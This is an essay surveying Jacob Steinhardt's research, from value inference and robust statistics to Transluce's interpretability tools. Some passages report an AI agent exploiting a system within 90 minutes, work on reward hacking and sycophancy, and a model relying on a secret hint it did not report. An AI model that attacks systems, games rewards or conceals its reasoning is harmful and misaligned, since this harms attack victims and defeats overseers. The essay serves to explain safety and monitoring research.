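The 2016 paper left out security, but the 2015 essay's warning about it has since come partly true. Steinhardt had imagined a small group using AI to take over internet-connected devices such as cars and use them as weapons, perhaps gaining a decisive military advantage. The group could start with little computing power and gain more by hijacking other people's machines. He noted that the largest network of hijacked computers up to then had included 30 million. AI would also be hard to restrict because, unlike a nuclear weapon, it needs no special raw material. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015), he added that software able to learn about each hacked system would let a few people control many more machines and could help them impersonate their victims.

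According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, causing harm that ranged from outages to compromised systems. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent given only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

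AI now lets people with modest resources attack more targets, and its spread has been hard to control. The military part of the scenario, with its hacked cars, does not appear in these reports. Steinhardt expected such attacks to be hard to detect in advance, but the British officials pointed out that fast, large-scale attacks leave plenty of traces for defenders to follow. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the officials as saying that none of the weaknesses is new and that the tools provide "no new capability". On this evidence, AI has so far made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, which is roughly what Steinhardt meant by extending the reach of a small group.

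### Good predictions, wrong values

The two 2017 posts, *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* (10 January) and *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (7 February), returned to the problem of an AI being mistaken about what people want. Evans, who co-wrote the second, was researching how to infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

A person's values are a latent variable, which a model includes but nobody observes. Researchers train the model to predict things they can observe, such as actions, and hope it will also infer the latent variables correctly. It generally does if it is well-specified and has enough data. If it is mis-specified, there may be no correct answer to infer.

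Steinhardt gives the example of a straight line fitted to a quadratic curve. The curve y = x² gets steeper as x increases from 0, so it has no single true slope. The best line has a slope of 1 if the values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The first line's typical error is only 0.07 on the first range but 1.16 on the second, more than fifteen times as large.

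Unlike slopes, values may be something a person really has, even if the model is wrong about how they lead to choices. But as Steinhardt pointed out, calling a variable "the utility function" does not make it one. In his example, shoppers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data leave out the temperature. The model might link their preference to something else that happened to vary with the weather, or underestimate how much they care about which drink they get. It could still predict sales well in similar conditions. A more serious example was the design of timber auctions, which requires predicting how bidders will behave under new rules.

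The post with Evans applied this to inverse reinforcement learning. In the Bayesian version, the learner starts with a prior over reward functions, which describe how much a person values each outcome. For each function, it calculates how likely someone with those values would be to act as the person did, then updates by Bayes' rule. That calculation needs a model of how people choose, and if the model is wrong, the learner draws the wrong conclusions about the person's values.

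One of their examples is someone who walks to a café that has already closed. Suppose the learner starts with a 90 per cent probability that she wants coffee and a 10 per cent probability that she wants a walk. It assumes that she knows the opening hours, so it gives her only a 1 per cent chance of taking this route if she wants coffee, against 30 per cent if she wants a walk. After she takes it, the learner puts the probability that she wanted a walk at 77 per cent. If it had allowed for her not knowing the hours, and so given her a 50 per cent chance of taking the route if she wanted coffee, the same calculation would have put the probability that she wanted coffee at 94 per cent.

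Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation of another case. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. Many people do this with tasks they care about because they give too much weight to immediate effort. Suppose that doing the work has a value of −1 to her, that finishing it brings a reward of 2.1 a day later, and that she divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d (hyperbolic discounting). Working today is then worth 2.1/2 − 1, or 0.05, but planning to work tomorrow is worth 2.1/3 − 1/2, or 0.20. The comparison is the same each day, so she keeps putting the work off until she has no days left to delay.

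In the simulation, one learner modeled Alice's choices as optimal apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the ninth day, it attributed all her behavior to noise and returned to roughly its original estimate. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

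Better predictions do not always lead to better inferences about values. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve a goal on the hundredth. A model that infers she enjoys boring work predicts 99 days correctly, while one that infers her goal but gets two days wrong predicts 98, so anyone choosing by accuracy will pick the wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans considered the objection that the detail in real behaviour should favour the model that infers the goal. They replied that linguists had once had similar hopes for language models with built-in grammar, but that simpler models predicting each word from the words before it had done better.

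### Whether better data would help

In his January post, Steinhardt had proposed a stricter test. A model should predict well both in situations that have arisen and in many others that could. No straight line passes this test for y = x², and a learner that infers the coffee drinker wanted a walk would fail it when the café was open. He admitted it was unclear how to train a model on situations nobody had observed.

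By February he and Evans had found a case that the test does not solve. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the danger or expects to relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of situations, but they thought it could still be false. They suggested looking at the choices people make after reflection, which could include taking advice or trying out the options, though they knew of no practical and safe way for an AI to learn from these choices. One reader thought Bob does prefer smoking and only believes he doesn't. Both views predict the same behaviour, so no record of it could settle the disagreement.

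Another commenter thought the real fault in these examples was limited data, since a well-specified model can also go wrong if it has too little data, and a mis-specified one goes wrong because its data, however plentiful, are not varied enough. This is partly right. Steinhardt and Evans themselves worried that companies have many brief records of different people and few long records of one person, which makes long-term plans hard to infer. But varied data would not make a straight line the right model. Points spread evenly from 0 to 2 give a slope of 2, which is no more correct than 1 or 3, though they make the poor fit easier to notice. Alice's two learners were given data from the same nine days and reached different conclusions because their models differed.

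A third reader expected a capable AI to notice a poor fit and try other models until one worked. This works when the poor fit leads to bad predictions, but a model can be wrong about a person's values and still predict their behaviour well. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's rewards and their way of choosing from behaviour alone. Someone who always picks what she likes best behaves exactly like someone with the opposite tastes who always picks what she likes least. The paper therefore proposes learning from data how behaviour relates to rewards. This requires examples labelled with the rewards, and Steinhardt had argued in 2015 that such labels would be unreliable for people's deepest values.

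Later results have mostly supported the warning about small errors. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a very mild error in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. Other papers study particular mistakes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), which cites the post with Evans, deals with learners that are wrong about which options a person had. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that people behave in a fixed way, and infers preferences from someone who is still learning.

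Some mistakes are fairly harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a learner is wrong about how randomly a person acts, this only rescales the rewards it infers. If her choices are twice as sensitive to her preferences as the learner assumes, it will think all her preferences are twice as strong as they are, but still rank them correctly. This error would matter mainly to a system weighing her preferences against someone else's.

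The same paper also analyses people who are slightly mistaken about their goal. It splits the learner's total error into an estimation error, which more observations can shrink, and a fixed gap between the person's true rewards and the rewards that explain her behaviour. The analysis assumes that the gap is small, which would be reasonable for an expert demonstrating a task. This assumption would not hold for Alice, whose first six days look like those of someone who doesn't care about her paper, or for Bob, if he does not value smoking.

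## Research advice, robust learning and later safety work, 2016 to 2026

### Estimating an average from corrupted data

In the *Fervent Defense*, Steinhardt had argued for methods whose guarantees hold even when an adversary picks the data. Much of his PhD research went into proving such guarantees. On his Stanford page, he said he wanted systems that are "provably secure against all attacks under a meaningful and well-defined threat model". A threat model is a precise statement of what an attacker can do. This work belongs largely to robust statistics, the study of estimators that stay accurate when part of the data is corrupted.

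A basic problem in the field is to estimate an average when an adversary has supplied some of the data. Suppose a company holds a million records, each with 10,000 measurements, and an adversary wrote 100,000 of them. The company wants the average of the 900,000 genuine records but does not know which ones they are. Discarding records that lie far from the rest is not enough. If the genuine records centre on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a typical one lies about 100 units from the centre (the square root of 10,000), because small deviations in each measurement add up. If the adversary places all the fake records 100 units out in the same direction, none of them looks unusually distant, but together they shift the average by 10 units.

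In *Resilience*, Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) identified a property of the genuine data that makes a good estimate possible. A set of points is resilient if removing any small fraction of them barely moves the mean. Formally, a set is (σ, ε)-resilient around a centre μ if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points has a mean within σ of μ. The genuine records in the example are resilient because their standard deviation is 1, so deleting up to a ninth of them can move their mean by at most 0.35 units.

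The company can therefore look for any set of 900,000 records that is as resilient as it assumes the genuine records are, and use that set's mean as its estimate. At least one such set exists, because the genuine records qualify. A short proof shows that the mean of any other such set is also a good estimate.

1. The chosen set and the genuine set each contain 900,000 of the million records, so they share at least 800,000.
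2. Those shared records make up at least eight ninths of each set, so deleting at most a ninth of either set leaves only the overlap.
3. By resilience, the mean of the overlap is within 0.35 of the genuine mean and within 0.35 of the chosen set's mean.
4. The estimate is therefore off by at most 0.71 units, however the adversary chose his records.

If a fraction ε of the records is fake, with ε below one half, the same argument requires the genuine records to be resilient to deleting a fraction ε/(1 − ε) of them, and the error is at most 2σ. The regret bounds of 2014 required no assumption about the data, but they only compared a learner with the best adviser in a set. This bound limits the distance from the right answer, which is more useful, but it depends on an assumption about the genuine records.

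Searching through every set of 900,000 records would take far too long, but Steinhardt and his co-authors also gave an efficient algorithm for data whose variance is bounded in every direction. In the example, the fake records raise the variance along their own direction from 1 to about 900, so a computer can find that direction and filter out the points responsible. The error then grows in proportion to √ε, as long as the adversary controls at most a quarter of the data.

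If an adversary controls half the data, no method can always find the right answer, because he can copy the genuine records and shift the copy, and no one can tell from the data which version is real. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) therefore let the learner return a short list of estimates, at least one of which must be accurate. They showed how to do this efficiently even when only a small fraction α of the data is genuine. Their error bound grows roughly as 1/√α, so cutting the genuine share from 40 to 10 per cent about doubles it. The method works because fake data do little harm unless they differ substantially from the genuine data, in which case they tend to form their own clusters. A few hand-checked records can then be used to identify the right estimate, and the number needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the list.

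With Liang and others, Steinhardt also wrote *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) and *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018). A certified defence has a proven limit on the damage that a stated class of attacks can do. Data poisoning attacks tamper with the training data, while adversarial examples are altered inputs to a finished model.

None of these results solves the problem in his 2017 posts about human values. They assume that some of the data are an unbiased sample of what the learner is meant to estimate. If everybody puts off tedious work, a learner that treats delay as indifference will be wrong about everyone, and no subset of the data will be free of that bias.

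### Which step to do first

Steinhardt's December 2018 essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* is about how to order the parts of a project when any of them might fail. He used to start with the easy parts, but often an obstacle in the hard part would then ruin the whole plan, and he would have to throw the earlier work away. Starting with the hardest part is not always better, since a part can be hard because it is likely to fail or merely because it takes a long time.

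Suppose a project has two steps, and both must succeed. Step A takes 8 hours and has a 90 per cent chance of success. Step B takes 20 hours and has a 40 per cent chance. Someone who starts with A spends 8 hours, and then 20 more if A succeeds, for an expected total of 8 + 0.9 × 20 = 26 hours. Starting with B takes 20 + 0.4 × 8 = 23.2 hours, so B should come first even though it is the longer step.

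The same sum gives the general rule. Suppose A takes a hours and succeeds with probability p, and B takes b hours and succeeds with probability q. Starting with A takes a + pb hours on average, and starting with B takes b + qa. So A should come first when (1 − p)/a is greater than (1 − q)/b, meaning that the step with the higher chance of failure per hour should come first. In the example, that chance is 1.25 per cent per hour for A and 3 per cent for B, so B should come first.

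Sorting the steps by the same ratio is also enough when there are more of them. Steinhardt thought that the calculation then became intractable, because one would have to compare every possible order, and ten steps can go in about 3.6 million orders. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews research on the equivalent problem of testing a system that works only if all its parts work, where sorting by this ratio is optimal for any number of independent tests.

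To avoid the supposed difficulty, Steinhardt used a second model, in which a failure can appear at any moment instead of only at the end of a step. The two models can rank tasks differently. In one of his examples, a 30-minute task has a 90 per cent chance of success and a 4-hour task has a 40 per cent chance. If failures appear only at the end, the short task should come first. If they can appear at any time, the long task should come first, because a failed attempt at it will often end early. The expected time spent on it falls from 4 hours to about 2.6, which gives it a failure rate of 23 per cent per hour, against 21 for the short task. Steinhardt expected both models to be somewhat wrong in practice, and he said that he had made up the numbers in his examples.

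The rule can also fail when the steps depend on each other. In a proof, for example, a weak result in one step may make the next step harder. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is NP-complete when test results are not independent, so no polynomial-time method is known. The rule also treats finished work as worthless if a later step fails, but partial results can be useful. Suppose that completing step A would save 6 hours on some other project even if B failed. Starting with A then leaves a usable result 54 per cent of the time, which saves 3.2 hours on average, more than the 2.8 extra hours this order takes.

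Steinhardt thought researchers could gain more by looking for a quick test of each step before trying to complete it, which he called de-risking. Someone planning to build a large dataset and train a model on it could first download a few thousand examples and read some of them. In the two-step example, if a two-hour trial would expose two thirds of the cases in which B will fail, running the trial first cuts the expected total from 23.2 hours to 17.2, which saves much more time than reordering the steps does.

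His other advice was mostly about ruling out ideas quickly. A plan with three steps and ten ways to attempt each has 1,000 combinations to try, unless the researcher can test the steps separately. Steinhardt therefore tried to find out why an attempt had failed, so he could discard all similar attempts at once. He warned that a single failed experiment is weak evidence against the general approach, since it may have tested only one of a thousand versions. For the same reason, he was less keen than most people on publishing negative results, unless the researcher could explain the failure.

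Steinhardt wrote that he had made little progress for over a year before adopting this method, and that afterwards he finished a project every four months on average. He expected it to at least double the productivity of readers who were not already doing something similar. This is one person's experience, and he acknowledged that other changes had contributed to the improvement.

### A new safety agenda and a change of mind

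In 2021 Steinhardt returned to the question of what safety researchers should work on. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, sets out four areas: robustness (withstanding unusual events and attacks), monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour), alignment (building models that pursue human values) and external safety (using machine learning to reduce risks in how people handle AI systems, such as cyber-attacks).

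The paper's criticisms of trained models are close to those in the 2015 essay, but it gives much more attention to competition. Hendrycks and colleagues used the example of Boeing, which made unsafe design choices on the 737 MAX to keep up with a rival. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. They also argued for starting safety work early, citing an estimate that engineers make about 75 per cent of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development.

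The paper recommended that researchers consider a wider range of attacks than the small alterations to an input that most of them studied. Malicious software, for example, does not need to look almost identical to a harmless program, as long as it gets past the detector. Certified defences are also limited in this way, because their guarantees cover only the attacks in the threat model.

In January 2022 Steinhardt began a series on Bounded Regret called *More Is Different for AI*, about two ways of thinking about future risks. One, which he called Engineering, extrapolates from the failures of existing systems. The other, Philosophy, starts from very advanced systems and relies on thought experiments, such as Bostrom's AI that turns everything into paperclips. Steinhardt said he had begun mostly on the Engineering side but now thought most machine learning researchers greatly underrated Philosophy.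 In 2014 he had considered Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a smile-maximiser a poor test case.

In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, Steinhardt argued that the history of AI itself gives reason to expect that extrapolation will fail. He listed four occasions when an increase in scale had changed what AI could do.

- Around 1995, cheaper storage made it practical to learn from large datasets.
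- Around 2015, faster computers allowed deep neural networks to overtake simpler methods.
- In 2020, the language model GPT-3 could do new tasks after seeing a few examples, although nobody had trained it to do so.
- In 2021, researchers reported "grokking". A network that had memorised its training examples after 1,000 steps still failed on new ones, but it had learned to solve nearly all of them by a million steps.

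The gaps between these changes shrank from 20 years to five and then to one, so extrapolating from them suggests that trends will break more and more often. Steinhardt admitted that he had probably chosen the examples selectively and remembered recent ones better, but he offered to bet on more such changes. The examples also differ greatly in importance. The first made machine learning a practical approach to AI, whereas grokking had appeared on small artificial datasets of logic and arithmetic.

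One commenter objected that all this evidence came from Engineering and that Steinhardt had not shown that Philosophy predicted anything better. Steinhardt replied that he was not claiming it did. He thought most of his field gave about 95 per cent of the weight to empirical evidence and 5 per cent to philosophy. He recommended weights closer to equal, and his own were 70 and 30. The objection still has some force, because showing that trends will break does not show that thought experiments can predict how.

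Steinhardt's answer was to combine several sources of evidence. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022) proposed using thought experiments to supplement comparisons with existing AI systems and with humans. He expected that some important failures would be absent from existing systems and would then appear too quickly for researchers to wait for them. This extended his 2015 worry that a fast-learning AI would leave no time for trial and error. But he disagreed with Philosophy mainly because he thought well-chosen experiments on current systems could reveal a lot about future ones. Most of his later research consists of such experiments.

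### Transluce and the inside of language models

Steinhardt's posts from late 2023 and early 2024, under the forum name jsteinhardt, include work on forecasting and on how often catastrophes have happened. In October 2024 he announced Transluce, a non-profit research lab he founded with the neuroscientist Sarah Schwettmann and now runs. It builds tools that use AI to study other AI systems. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he says language models are "good at processing data at scale", so they can search large numbers of conversations for patterns that should not be there. One of the lab's tools, Docent, analyses the long transcripts that AI agents produce. According to MATS's project description for prospective researchers, *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt*, the two also study sycophancy, self-harm and reward hacking.

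The table compares this work and the 2021 paper with the five research directions that Steinhardt proposed in 2015.

| Direction in 2015 | *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) | Work at Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms that learn goals | One of the four areas, alignment | Detecting signs of bad goals, such as reward hacking |
| Theory of learning from indirect evidence | Not one of the four areas | Learns from indirect evidence, but measures accuracy instead of proving it |
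| Transparent reasoning | Part of monitoring | A central aim, pursued by explaining models after training |
| Studies of particular risks with outside experts | External safety, which applies machine learning to risks such as cyber-attacks | No close counterpart |
| Formal verification | Provable robustness, as one topic within robustness | No close counterpart |

Steinhardt has remained interested in transparency, but proofs have become much less prominent in his work. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page for job-seekers, describes a Transluce method that puts a lower bound on how often a model behaves in a specified way. The method helps find rare bad behaviour that ordinary tests miss. But a lower bound can only prove that a model misbehaves at least that often, and proving that it is safe would require an upper bound, like the limits on error in his work on corrupted data.

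Most of the interpretability research concerns activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk in December 2024, Steinhardt reported that fairly small open models could describe what makes individual neurons active at least as well as people could. A year later, in *Scalable end-to-end interpretability*, he took a position between two camps, much as he had in statistics. He thought pragmatic researchers, who test their methods on measurable safety problems, paid too little attention to how networks combine simple parts into complex ones. Ambitious researchers want to understand networks completely from the bottom up, which he thought might be impossible. He proposed training AI assistants to do the interpreting.

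*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which Steinhardt co-authored, describes such an assistant, built at Transluce. An encoder takes the activations of the model under study, which are 4,096 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). It compares them with 32,768 learned concepts and keeps only the 16 most active. A decoder, itself a language model, uses these concepts to answer questions about the model under study, such as whether it assumes that the user is a woman. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts it keeps have to be useful for many questions. People can inspect the few concepts behind any answer.

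The assistant learned mainly from ordinary web text. The model under study read a passage, the encoder passed on concepts from part of it, and the decoder was trained to predict the next words. This needed no human labels. The researchers then trained the decoder on questions about what the model believed about its users, covering 78 attributes such as marital status, and tested it on two others, age and gender. With enough web text, it did about as well as LatentQA, an earlier method that Steinhardt developed with Alexander Pan and Lijie Chen, which gives the decoder all the activations instead of a few concepts.

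The assistant could also detect things that the model did not report, including its use of a secret hint to answer a question. However, restricting the decoder to a few concepts hurt its performance on some complex tasks, and the concepts became little easier to interpret after about 100 million tokens of training. Other researchers have continued with the general approach. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews methods that describe activations in ordinary language, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites both LatentQA and the newer assistant.

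The problem from the 2017 posts recurs in this research, with a language model in place of a person. A model's beliefs about a user are a latent variable, so the researchers inferred them from whether the model answered several questions consistently, and they describe the resulting labels as noisy. The concepts' automatically written descriptions can also be misleading. In one test, the decoder had to determine whether the model assumed that a user was male, and the relevant concepts were described as "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'", although neither name was in the conversation. The concepts probably respond to something broader about men, which would make them useful for prediction even though their descriptions are wrong.

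The same difficulty affects the paper's most interesting example. When the model refuses a harmful request, its stated reason is usually to protect the user, but the decoder's explanation is legal liability, and liability-related concepts are active inside the model. Huang and colleagues suggest that liability is a hidden influence on the model's behaviour, though they call such applications speculative. The concepts could also be active simply because harmful requests and legal trouble often appear together in text. Suppressing those concepts and checking whether the model still refuses would be a more direct test.
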